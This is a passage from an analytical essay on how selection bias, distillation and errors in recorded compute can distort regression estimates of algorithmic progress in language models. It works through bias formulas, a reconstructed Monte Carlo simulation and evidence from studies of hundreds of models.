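Estimated progress is negative when s exceeds g/δ, which is 0.71 in the table. The regression then attributes more than the total improvement to compute growth, so algorithms appear to have become worse. This is more likely when compute grows quickly relative to algorithms. With an s of 0.25 and true progress of 1, the estimate is 20% too low if compute does not grow, 48% too low if it grows by 1.4 a year, and 80% too low if it grows by 3. The method is therefore less accurate during rapid scaling, even if the pattern of selection stays the same.

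A researcher who has an estimate and wants to know the truth can turn the formula around:

g = ĝ + s·(ĝ + δ)

With the central estimate of 0.99 and compute growth of 1.4, each increase of 0.1 in s raises the true rate by about 0.24. Algorithms would have improved 4.3-fold a year if s were 0.2, and 1.7-fold if it were −0.2. True progress would be zero at an s of about −0.41. Since language-model algorithms surely improved between 2012 and 2023, s was probably above that value, if the single-input formula is a fair description. This limit is rough because the estimate of Ho and colleagues comes from a formula with two inputs.

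### What changes when the assumptions fail

The arguments below extend the algebra above to departures from the simplified model that Whitfill's note does not work through. Findings from other studies are attributed to those studies by name.

Hidden quality has no trend within the sample, but the sample's trend in quality may differ from the field's. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* notes that developers of large proprietary models often do not disclose parameter and token counts. Good models may therefore drop out of the data over time. If the average quality of sampled models changes by m a year relative to the field, the estimate becomes (g + m − δs)/(1 + s). Even with no selection on compute, the estimate would be wrong by m.

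Progress that does not follow a straight line also causes bias. Suppose every developer adopts a much better architecture in the same year, and compute jumps at about the same time. Quality and compute are then both below their trends before the jump and above them after it, so s is positive even if all developers of the same date have equally good algorithms. Something like this may have happened with the transformer, which appeared in 2017. Ho and colleagues depict a sharp increase in compute around 2018 and 2019. They also found a pronounced difference in the pace of progress before and after the start of 2017, though not for later cutoff years. Estimating a separate effect for each period, instead of a single straight line, would remove this part of the bias but leave the bias from selection among models of the same date.

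**Errors in recorded compute.** If the data set overstates a model's compute, the model's algorithms look worse than they are. High recorded compute then goes with low apparent quality, which has the same effect as negative selection. If the errors are unrelated to true compute, s is minus the share of the variance in detrended recorded compute that comes from errors. For example, if the typical error is a factor of 2 and true compute has a standard deviation of 2.2 in natural logarithms, that share is about 9%, and the estimate in the table's example rises from 2.7-fold to 3.5-fold a year.

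Whitfill notes that the argument for parameters alone mirrors the one for data. But when the formula includes both, a correlation between hidden quality and one input can also bias the estimated slope for the other. For example, a developer with unusually clean text may also train unusually large models, and the benefit of the clean text would then look like a benefit of more parameters. The covariance between data and hidden quality therefore no longer determines the direction of the bias by itself.

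If all developers kept parameters and tokens in a fixed proportion and had similar scaling slopes for both, the formula would hold approximately with compute as the only input. But in the data of Ho and colleagues, the ratio of parameters to tokens varies by more than five orders of magnitude. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding how the bias works than for correcting their result exactly.

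If part of the loss is irreducible, a given proportional fall in the rest produces a smaller proportional fall in the total, so a slope measured on the log of total loss is shallower than the true β. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used an irreducible loss of 1.9 for its experiments on web text. With that value, a model with a total loss of 3.8 would have a slope only half as steep as the true β.

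Leaving out the irreducible loss affects the time coefficient in nearly the same way as the slope, because better algorithms and more data reduce the same removable part of the loss. The two errors roughly cancel in the ratio, so the formula for ĝ still holds approximately even though the slope is no longer β(1 + s). A regression slope flatter than the one from controlled experiments is therefore not proof of selection, since this omission would also flatten the slope, with little effect on estimated progress.

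When Ho and colleagues included an irreducible loss as a robustness check, the halving time changed only from 8.4 to 8.8 months. But the fitted value of this loss was about zero for the larger WikiText collection, with an upper limit of 0.25, so the alternative formula was almost the same as the original. They acknowledge that their data cannot determine the irreducible loss well. The check therefore does little to support the estimate.

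**Algorithms that change the scaling slope.** The formula assumes that a better algorithm multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models (1.6 million to 29 million parameters) and comparing how their losses fell with compute. They used a modern transformer, a transformer with four newer components reverted to older versions, and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network common before 2017. The two transformers had nearly the same slope. The LSTM's slope was flatter, so its disadvantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

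An algorithm of this kind can make s positive even if no developer has better methods than another. Suppose everybody uses transformers and the researcher measures quality relative to an LSTM. Larger models gain more from the transformer, so their measured quality is higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's newsletter post for Epoch AI, gives the transformer's advantage in these experiments as 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Over that range, log quality rises by about 0.4 for each unit of log compute, so s is about 0.4. The experiments were far smaller than most published models, so s could be quite different at larger scales.

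Whether this counts as a bias depends on the reference algorithm. In a sample consisting only of transformers, the regression would estimate the transformer's steeper slope. This slope is right for predicting what a developer with a transformer would gain from more compute, but too steep for one who still has an LSTM. The true rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold.

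Observational studies have found little sign of changing slopes. When Ho and colleagues allowed progress only through changes in the slopes, the formula predicted new models about as badly as one with no algorithmic progress. When they allowed both kinds of progress, nearly all of it came from the constant multiplier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* also found no statistically significant change in the compute slope across its three periods. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the slope in such data is β(1 + s). An increase in β could go unnoticed if s also fell, and a change in s alone could be mistaken for a change in β.

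## What the simulation shows

The formula gives the size of the bias only if the selection coefficient is known, and nobody has measured it for the data of Ho and colleagues. To check the theorem and gauge how large the error could be, Whitfill ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many artificial data sets at random and applies the same method to each. Whitfill chose the true rate of progress in these data sets and could therefore see how far off each estimate was. In *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, Morris, White and Crowther (2019) describe this as a key strength of simulations, but they also note that a simulation gives results for specific scenarios, while algebra may cover many at once.

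### How the simulation works

Whitfill's simulation uses the real dataset sizes and publication dates collected by Ho and colleagues, so its datasets grow as fast and vary as much as the real ones. Only the hidden quality and the resulting losses are invented. The scaling slope β is 0.37, from Besiroglu and colleagues' 2024 reanalysis of controlled experiments. The simulation sets true progress in data efficiency, which is how much developers get out of each token, at 0.45 a year, half of the 0.90 that Ho and colleagues found.

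Hidden quality follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation, σ, is half the average cumulative progress in the sample. A model's cumulative progress is 0.45 times the number of years between a reference date and its publication. For example, if the reference date were 2012 and the average model came from 2019, average cumulative progress would be 3.15 and σ would be about 1.6. A model one standard deviation above the average for its date would then get almost five times as much out of each token as the average model.

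Whitfill varied the correlation between hidden quality and log dataset size from −1 to 1, kept hidden quality uncorrelated with the date, and ran 1,000 simulations for each value. A reader with the data could repeat this as follows:

1. Regress log dataset size on the date and keep the residuals, u, which have standard deviation σ_u.
2. Choose a correlation ρ. For each model, draw a random number z from a standard normal distribution, remove any chance trend in z over time, and set hidden quality to ε = σ·(ρ·u/σ_u + √(1 − ρ²)·z).
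3. Calculate each model's log loss as ln L = constant − 0.37·(ln D + 0.45·t + ε).
4. Regress ln L on ln D and t by ordinary least squares, and divide the time coefficient by the coefficient on ln D.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random numbers 1,000 times, and average the estimates.

As in the bias formula, the slope cancels out of the estimated rate of progress, so a slope of 0.04 would give the same estimates as 0.37.

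The value of σ matters a great deal, but Whitfill's note gives the rule for calculating it but not the resulting number or the reference date. Morris and colleagues reviewed 97 simulation studies that generated data from a formula, and 91 reported their parameters. The reference date affects how much developers differ in this simulation, although it is arbitrary in the scaling law, where moving it changes only the constant. With a reference date of 2017 instead of 2012, σ in the example above would be 0.45 instead of 1.6, and a model one standard deviation above average would be only 1.6 times as efficient as its contemporaries.

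The formula in step 2 is one way to meet Whitfill's conditions, and it uses the correlation between hidden quality and detrended dataset size. Whitfill describes ρ as the correlation with log dataset size itself, but that correlation cannot reach −1 or 1 under these conditions because log dataset size has a trend and hidden quality has none. If the trend accounted for a quarter of the variance in log dataset size, for example, the correlation could not go beyond ±√0.75, or about ±0.87. The ends of Whitfill's scale must therefore refer to something slightly different, perhaps the correlation with detrended size, or the correlation before he removed the trend from hidden quality. Morris and colleagues warn that an adjustment during data generation can produce data that differ from what the researcher wanted. This problem does not undermine the general pattern, but 0.5 on the scale may not be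 a correlation of exactly 0.5 in the simulated data.

### The results and the formula

The true rate of progress in the simulation was 45% a year. Whitfill's estimates averaged 16.5% at a correlation of 0.5 and 93% at a correlation of −0.5, and both errors are in the direction the theorem predicts. These percentages are logarithmic rates multiplied by 100, so 45% means growth by a factor of e^0.45 a year, an annual increase of 57%. Whitfill has summarised the error as up to fourfold in either direction.

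The bias formula can reproduce these numbers, although Whitfill's note does not include the calculation. With growth in dataset size of δ and a selection coefficient of s at a correlation of 0.5, the two reported estimates give two equations:

0.165 + δ = (0.45 + δ)/(1 + s)

0.93 + δ = (0.45 + δ)/(1 − s)

The solution is δ = 0.95 and s = 0.25, to two decimal places. This value of δ means that datasets in the sample grew about 2.6-fold a year. Two equations with two unknowns nearly always have a solution, so this agreement proves little. A test is to use the same values to predict another result, the fourfold overstatement that Whitfill reported at a correlation of −1. Since s is proportional to the correlation when σ is fixed, it should be about −0.51 there. The formula then gives an estimate of 1.91, or 4.2 times the true rate, which matches Whitfill's result.

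| Correlation | s | Estimated log rate (true rate: 0.45) | Data efficiency grows per year by a factor of | Data needed for a given loss halves every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.51 | 1.91 | 6.7 | 4 months |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.93 (simulated) | 2.5 | 9 months |
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.57 | 18 months |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.165 (simulated) | 1.18 | 50 months |
| 1 | 0.51 | −0.02 | 0.98 | never |

At a correlation of 1, the researcher would conclude that algorithms had not improved at all. The estimate is a quarter of the true rate at a correlation of about 0.6 and reaches zero at about 0.93, so the understatement can exceed fourfold. As the estimate approaches zero, the ratio of the true rate to the estimate becomes arbitrarily large, so the difference between them is a better measure of the error.

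Measured by that difference, a negative correlation causes a larger error than a positive correlation of the same size. A correlation of −0.5 raises the estimate by 0.48, while a correlation of 0.5 lowers it by 0.29. At −1 and 1, the errors are 1.46 and 0.47, because the regression in effect divides the growth of effective data, 1.40 a year, by 0.49 and 1.51 respectively.

The formula applies to a very large sample. Each simulated run has only a couple of hundred models, so its estimate contains some random error. Averaging 1,000 runs reduces this error to about a thirtieth of its size in a single run, which is why the averages can agree so closely with the formula.

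### How much depends on the assumed spread

Whitfill warns that the numbers are sensitive to the distribution of hidden quality, especially its variance, and that readers should not take the exact magnitudes too seriously. The rule for σ is a convenient choice that Whitfill does not base on measured differences between developers. The simulation varies the correlation but keeps σ fixed, so it does not show how sensitive the results are to σ. The next table uses the formula to give the estimated log rate for three values of σ, with everything else as before.

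| Correlation | Half the spread | Whitfill's spread | Twice the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.93 | 1.91 | no stable value |
| −0.75 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 5.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 1.91 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.165 | −0.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.06 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 0.165 | −0.02 | −0.26 |

With half the spread, the estimate is never more than about twice the true rate, even if better algorithms always go with smaller datasets. With twice the spread, it is 11 times the true rate at a correlation of −0.75. At a correlation of −1, the selection coefficient is also about −1, where the formula breaks down. The fourfold figure therefore depends on the value chosen for σ. A rule that gave a maximum of twofold, or no maximum, would be just as easy to defend.

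Correlation and spread enter the formula only as a product, so a correlation of −0.5 with Whitfill's spread has the same effect as a correlation of −1 with half the spread. With Whitfill's spread, even a correlation of 0.1 lowers the estimate from 0.45 to 0.38, and one of −0.1 raises it to 0.53.

Assuming faster progress would also have made developers in the simulation differ more, because σ is defined as a fraction of cumulative progress. Whitfill's choice of 0.45 as "roughly half" fits the first version of the original paper, but in the NeurIPS version, after a review of the data, Ho and colleagues report coefficients of 0.038 and 0.030, a ratio of about 1.27. Half of that is 0.63. With this rate and the same rule for σ, the estimate at a correlation of −0.5 would be 2.4 times the true rate instead of 2.1 times, if the growth and spread of dataset sizes stayed the same.

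The simulation also simplifies the regression it is meant to represent. Ho and colleagues gave each benchmark its own constants, while Whitfill's formula has one constant for all models. This could matter because early models in the sample often trained only on the benchmark's own training text, which has about 1 million words in the Penn Treebank and about 100 million in the larger WikiText collection. Much of the variation in dataset size is therefore between benchmarks, and separate constants would absorb part of it. If they halved the spread of detrended dataset size, the bias would change as much as if the spread of hidden quality had doubled, and the right-hand column of the table would apply.

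### What the simulation leaves open

Whitfill's results confirm the algebra and show that a several-fold error is possible with the real dataset sizes and dates, if developers differ as much as he assumed. The results can't be used to estimate the real correlation, because Whitfill chose every value of it himself. The simulation doesn't use Ho and colleagues' recorded losses, which might have held some trace of selection.

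As a rough comparison, the simulated regression would give a slope of 0.37 × 0.49 = 0.18 even at a correlation of −1, more than four times as steep as the 0.040 that Ho and colleagues estimated from the real losses. The selection coefficient would have to be about −0.89, outside the range of the simulation, to reduce a true slope of 0.37 to 0.040. If selection were the whole explanation for the flat slope, developers would have to differ considerably more than Whitfill assumed, and the overestimate would be far more than fourfold. There is no sign of so large an error in a later estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, they used slopes from within model families and estimated progress at about 3.5-fold a year, which they describe as consistent with the result of Ho and colleagues.

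## Do better algorithms go with more compute or with less?

Nobody records hidden quality, so the evidence on the sign of the correlation is indirect. It concerns how developers choose a model's scale and how models and their compute figures enter a data set. Whitfill gives an argument for each sign and says it is hard to know which is right.

### How developers choose their scale

A developer can usually judge an algorithm by testing it on a smaller model before paying for a large training run. In a January 2026 talk included in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Lin Junyang, technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said his team used a model with 1.8 billion parameters because it could not afford to run every experiment on one with 7 billion. Whether better algorithms go with more compute or with less depends partly on what a developer does after a good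 result.

In a simple demand model, an algorithm that is twice as good halves the price of effective compute. If the price elasticity of demand is η, a 1% lower price makes the developer want η% more effective compute. When quality rises by a factor of q, the developer wants q^η times as much effective compute, and therefore buys q^(η−1) times as much actual compute. If quality doubles and η = 2, the developer wants four times as much effective compute and buys twice as much actual compute, so better algorithms go with more compute. For the same doubling in quality, the developer buys the same amount of compute as before if η = 1, and half as much if η = 0.

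Whitfill's example of Anthropic beating xAI with modest data is close to the case of η = 0, because it assumes that Anthropic only wants the leading model and so has no reason to use more data. But companies usually want more than a lead over competitors, since a better model also attracts customers and can do more valuable work.

Spending on computers suggests an elasticity above 1. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* notes that the cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. From 1959 to 2000, spending on computers rose from a negligible share of the American economy to about 1%, though the rise did not continue. But these figures describe how a whole economy reacted when computing became cheaper for everyone. They provide little evidence about whether a developer with better algorithms than its competitors also trains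 larger models.

Developers also differ in scale for reasons unrelated to their algorithms, such as funding and access to chips. If those reasons account for a variance of σ_w² in detrended log compute, the selection coefficient is

s = (η − 1)·σ_ε² / ((η − 1)²·σ_ε² + σ_w²)

When σ_w equals σ_ε, an elasticity of 0 gives s = −0.5 and an elasticity of 2 gives s = 0.5. When σ_w is twice σ_ε, these values shrink to −0.2 and 0.2. So even if compute responds strongly to algorithm quality, the bias is small when money and chips mostly determine who trains the largest models, provided that money and chips don't also improve algorithms.

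### What rich developers can buy

Better algorithms probably go with more compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference through efficiency. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Leading companies spend most of their compute on experiments rather than on final training runs. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

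Experiments matter more if good algorithms take a lot of compute to find. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and small tests by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Large developers also gain more from algorithms whose benefits grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues point out.

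Data gives rich developers a further advantage, because algorithm quality as defined here includes the quality of the training text. Whitfill's argument for a positive correlation is that companies with the largest datasets tend to have strong data-engineering teams, and that skill in data engineering goes together with good algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, reports that companies spend billions of dollars a year on proprietary data from human experts, which is more than a university group can afford.

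How much of this ends up in hidden quality depends on how fast ideas spread. If competitors adopt an innovation immediately, it raises everyone's quality and becomes part of g. The inventor's advantage is often temporary. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, and several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Rich companies also use their good algorithms to train small models, which weakens the link between quality and compute for individual models.

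### Scarcity and the Chinese developers

Having little compute may itself make a developer more efficient. Lin said that American compute might exceed China's by one to two orders of magnitude, and that developers with little compute have to design algorithms and infrastructure together, while those with plenty have little incentive to do so. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes a similar view from Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group. According to Burke, Chinese laboratories had less compute because of American export controls, so they found ways to reduce the calculations in attention, the mechanism that relates each piece of text to the others, by an order of magnitude. Small developers can also take more technical risks, because a failed training run costs them less.

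Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), a Chinese report on a visit by American AI specialists to 14 Chinese laboratories, reports that China has an eighth of America's deployable compute and is two to three years behind in compute, but that its models are only six to eight months behind. From this gap it concludes that Chinese laboratories get four to seven times more out of each unit of compute than scaling laws would predict.

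This is weak evidence for a negative s. A country's total compute is a poor measure of the compute used for a particular model, and a short lag in performance could have other causes, including training on American models' outputs. Some of the savings also apply to running a model. For example, according to the report, a DeepSeek technique compresses the stored attention data by 93%, which saves memory when the model runs but doesn't necessarily reduce the training compute needed for a given loss.

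According to the Epoch AI essay, poorer developers probably innovate more slowly than richer ones. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, said at the same event as Lin that the gap with American models might be widening. Scarce compute gives developers a reason to look for efficient algorithms, but it also limits the experiments they can run to find them.

### Training on a larger model's outputs

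Distillation is firmer evidence for a negative correlation, because the usual compute count leaves out the training of the larger model, or teacher. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to filling in its database of AI models, includes the training compute of any pretrained base model used as a component, but a teacher is not a component of its student. The student therefore appears to have an unusually good algorithm, and since students are usually smaller than their teachers, high apparent quality goes with low compute.

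Epoch AI judges from patchy evidence that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, and by far more on narrow ones. One of its examples is the open model Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its training also involved other techniques, so sixfold is an upper limit on the reduction from distillation in that case. Suppose that distillation makes models with a tenth of the leaders' compute look three times as efficient, and does nothing for the leaders. Comparing the two groups would then give s = −0.48 (−log 3/log 10), even if their algorithms were otherwise equal.

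One model in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, shows how much an estimated reduction in compute can depend on which training is counted. The study tracks the smallest model from a major developer that reaches 15% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, after correcting for guessing. The required compute falls about 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the rest on 94 billion tokens, with the original as its teacher. The recorded compute matches the retraining alone. Training the original on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, almost six times as much as Flan UL2, so the 50-fold reduction disappears when that training is included.

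The error is also likely to change in size over time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that small models keep improving largely because the larger models that teach them improve, and that this explains most of the fall in the cost of running a model of a given quality. If so, part of the apparent progress of small models is a delayed effect of the compute used for large ones.

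American officials have alleged distillation on a much larger scale. According to Osmonbekov, three US security agencies said in September 2026 that six Chinese companies had trained on American models' outputs, and that this had let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it reported as $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. If they are true, some of the efficiency Burke attributes to scarcity came from American compute that was not counted.

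### Which models get noticed

Compute and algorithm quality can be negatively correlated in a data set even if they are uncorrelated in the field. Suppose half of all models use ten times more compute than the rest, and half of each group have algorithms 3.16 times better than the other half. Compute and quality are then unrelated. Now suppose the small models with worse algorithms perform so poorly that nobody notices them, so the data set omits them. The large models still have average quality, while the remaining small ones all have the better algorithms. In powers of ten, the large models' compute is 1 higher and their average quality is 0.25 lower, so s is −0.25. With the growth rates from the earlier two-developer example, a researcher would estimate tenfold progress a year when the true rate is 3.16-fold.

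Something similar happens when researchers collect notable models. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model counts as notable if its training cost more than $1 million, or at least 1% of the most expensive model's training cost if that is higher. A cheaper model needs more than 5,000 citations, a million monthly users, a state-of-the-art result or some equivalent distinction, though staff may also add a model for being unusually cost-efficient. Large models can therefore enter on cost alone, while small ones have to be remarkable in some other way. Epoch AI dropped the notability requirement when it studied Chinese compute trends, because Chinese models had been less likely to meet it.

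The database also favors the version of a model family that used the most compute. This leaves out smaller models with the same algorithm, which would have helped isolate the effect of compute.

Ho and colleagues used different rules. When a paper presented several models, they kept those that differed drastically in size, to show the effect of scale. Models from one paper tend to share a training method, so this choice probably moves s towards zero. In papers with ten or more models, they excluded minor variants and prioritised the models with the lowest perplexity in each category, which could favour efficient models. An alternative analysis that included all the models from each paper gave very similar results, so the team's own selection seems to matter little, though this analysis could not account for models that researchers never published.

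### Errors in recorded compute

The single-input formula shows why random recording errors act exactly like negative selection. Let R be the log of recorded compute, and suppose that it equals the log of true compute plus an error w. Log loss is then

ln L = constant − β·(R − w) − β·g·t − β·ε = constant − β·R − β·g·t − β·(ε − w)

The last bracket takes the place of hidden quality. If errors, true compute and quality are unrelated, the bracket's covariance with R is the negative of the errors' variance. Dividing that covariance by the variance of detrended recorded compute gives the value of s stated earlier, which is the negative of the errors' share of that variance.

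Epoch AI's guide gives three levels of confidence in its figures, each with a 90% interval. The table converts these intervals into values of s, assuming that every figure in the data set has the same level of confidence, that true compute has a standard deviation of 2.2 in natural logs, and that errors are normally distributed. As before, true progress is 2.7-fold a year and compute grows at 1.4.

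| Confidence in the compute figure | 90% interval | Selection coefficient s | Estimated efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | −0.08 | 3.4-fold |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | −0.29 | 7.2-fold |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | −0.47 | 24-fold |

These values are upper limits on the bias, since not every error behaves this way. If a researcher doesn't know how efficiently a developer used its chips and enters a typical value, the true figure varies around the recorded one. This error causes no bias because it is unrelated to recorded compute. Other compute estimates are inferred from test scores. The guide warns against using these to study how scores depend on compute, since they reproduce whatever relationship was assumed by whoever made the estimate.

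DeepSeek V3 illustrates the problem in the data of Mertens and colleagues. The study lists it at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches six times the model's full 671 billion parameters times its 14.8 trillion training tokens. But only 37 billion parameters process each token, and Epoch AI counts only the active parameters in such designs. That gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighteenth of the study's figure. An Epoch AI estimate of 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, supports the lower number.

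The other is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 10^27.6 FLOP. The study describes it as relatively inefficient for an OpenAI model, but it would also look inefficient if its compute were overstated. For large proprietary models, the only parameter and token counts the team could find were estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. The team calls these estimates highly uncertain, but found the same general patterns when it repeated the analysis without them.

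### What 809 models show

Mertens and colleagues have done the most to measure how developers differ. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, mainly from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and excluded reasoning models. Their regression explains the log-odds of a model's MMLU-Pro score, ln(y/(1 − y)), as the sum of a constant and four parts:

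- the effect of log training compute
- an effect for each of three publication periods, which measures progress shared by all developers
- an effect for each of ten main developers, and for groups of medium and large other developers, relative to small developers
- a residual for each model

Multiplying compute by ten raises the log-odds by 0.79. The log-odds are 0.69 higher in the last period, from July 2024 to March 2025, than in the first, which ended in September 2023. Dividing 0.69 by 0.79 gives 0.88 powers of ten, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. This is about 3.5-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods. The same method gives 11-fold shared progress on a mathematics test.

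Microsoft and Nvidia each have an estimated advantage of roughly 60-fold over small developers, and every other main developer is also estimated to do better than the small ones. The 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models is in addition to these differences.

The coefficients imply a factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek, 7 for Qwen and 23 for 01.AI, compared with 5 for Meta, 6 for Google, 9 for Anthropic, 10 for OpenAI and 13 for xAI. These figures do not show that Chinese developers are unusually efficient, although DeepSeek's is probably too low, given the compute recorded for V3. The coefficients also do not support the idea that Anthropic has better algorithms than xAI, though the uncertainty is far larger than the difference between the two.

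The study also compares each developer's efficiency with the average size of its models relative to others from the same period. Developers whose models are ten times larger have a compute factor 6.6 points lower, but the estimate is imprecise and not statistically significant. This comparison comes closest to measuring the sign of the correlation directly, and it is weak evidence that the correlation is negative.

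Even a precise result would not have settled the matter. The residuals cannot help, since they are uncorrelated with compute by construction. The developer effects are not forced to be uncorrelated with compute, but their values depend on the estimated slope. Let s_w be the selection coefficient among models by the same developer, and b the true increase in a developer's log quality per unit of its average log compute. The slope is then too steep by a factor of 1 + s_w, and a researcher who compares developers finds

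b̂ = (b − s_w) / (1 + s_w)

If larger developers are truly better (b = 0.2) and each developer also uses its best methods for its largest models (s_w = 0.3), b̂ is −0.08. Large developers then appear slightly inefficient even though both true correlations are positive. The ten main developers have an average factor of about 20, so a drop of 6.6 points corresponds to a b̂ of roughly −0.18. An s_w of just over 0.2 would produce that result even if there were no true difference between large and small developers.

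The estimates also depend a good deal on which models are included. The study repeats its regression for the main developers alone and for the smaller and larger halves of their models. The last column below shows the result of applying the study's conversion to the published coefficients.

| Models in the regression | Number | Effect of tenfold compute on log-odds | Shared progress, first to last period |
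|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5-fold |
| Main developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2-fold |
| Main developers, smaller half | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7-fold |
| Main developers, larger half | 61 | 0.47 | 51-fold |

The second and third estimates of progress are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Still, this pattern would be expected if selection or recording error differed between small and large models, since a flatter slope makes progress look faster. Narrowing the range of compute also magnifies any existing bias. Other explanations are possible, including a true slope that flattens at high scores.

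The same caution applies to the study's conclusion that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. If larger models also have better algorithms, some of that share is due to the algorithms.

### How large the selection coefficient could be

The earlier rough calculation of s from this study used standard deviations of about 1.4 natural logs for model efficiency and 2.2 for compute (σ_u), but it left out lasting differences between developers. The log factors of the ten main developers have a standard deviation of about 1.06, and including them raises the standard deviation of efficiency to r = 1.8.

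The efficiency figures need an adjustment before they go into the formula for s. They leave out the part of quality that is correlated with compute, and the study converted them into compute with a slope that may itself be wrong by a factor of 1 + s. Allowing for both gives

s = k / (1 − k), where k = (r/σ_u)·ρ/√(1 − ρ²)

The last column shows what true progress would be if these spreads also applied to the data of Ho and colleagues, whose central estimate is 2.7-fold a year.

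| Assumed correlation ρ | Selection coefficient s | True efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.32 | 1.2-fold |
| −0.3 | −0.21 | 1.6-fold |
| −0.1 | −0.08 | 2.2-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 3.3-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 6.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 24-fold |

With these changes, a correlation of 0.3 gives an s of 0.35 instead of the earlier 0.2. This is still only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because noise in the test scores pushes it up and the narrower spread of compute at any one date pushes it down.

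### Why the sign may differ between data sets

The mechanisms above do not apply equally to every sample. Ho and colleagues left out models that learn from a larger model's outputs, so distillation should have little effect on their estimate. Their sample also covers 2012 to 2023, mostly before the American export controls of October 2022. Differences between well-funded companies and university groups probably mattered more, and these tend to make the correlation between compute and algorithm quality positive.

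Their tests also create a different kind of negative correlation. In 2019, Transformer-XL reached a perplexity of 18.3 on the larger WikiText collection after training only on that collection's half a gigabyte or so of text. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 17.5 after training on 40 gigabytes of web pages and none of WikiText. GPT-2 had about 80 times more data but did only slightly better, because its training text resembled the test much less. In the regression, GPT-2 therefore appears to combine a large dataset with poor algorithm quality. Ho and colleagues list pretraining data among the details that make perplexity scores hard to compare. If their sample contains many such pairs, the regression underestimates the benefit of more data and overestimates the rate of algorithmic progress.

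In samples of recent models, distillation and uncertain compute figures both lower s. The publication filter should matter less for a public leaderboard than for a list of notable models, because a leaderboard excludes fewer unremarkable small models. In a sample of only the leading companies' largest models, few models were distilled from a larger one, and the advantages of money and experiments may be the main influence on s.

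Policy can also change the pattern. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the US government and American AI companies are clamping down on the methods Chinese developers have relied on. Scarcer chips would put more pressure on those developers to be efficient, while less distillation would remove some of the uncounted compute. Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to gain more from using AI in their own research, which would raise the correlation between compute and algorithm quality.

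The sign of the correlation is therefore unknown in general. In recent data, the mechanisms that would make it negative have better evidence, because distillation and recording errors are documented. The advantages of rich developers are plausible, but nobody has measured how much of them remains among models of the same date. For samples with many small distilled models or uncertain compute figures, an overestimate of algorithmic progress seems more likely than an underestimate. For the data of Ho and colleagues, the evidence is too mixed to say which is more likely.

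## What controlled training experiments show

Selection bias cannot arise in a controlled experiment, because the researcher decides how much compute and data each algorithm gets. Such experiments therefore help researchers judge the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Researchers can compare the scaling slope from experiments with the slope from published models. They can also measure how much compute particular innovations save and compare the combined savings with the estimated total.

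### The gap between the slopes

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Only the scale varied, and the data slope they reported was 0.285. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of these runs from the colours of the points in a published chart and fitted the same formula again:

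L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

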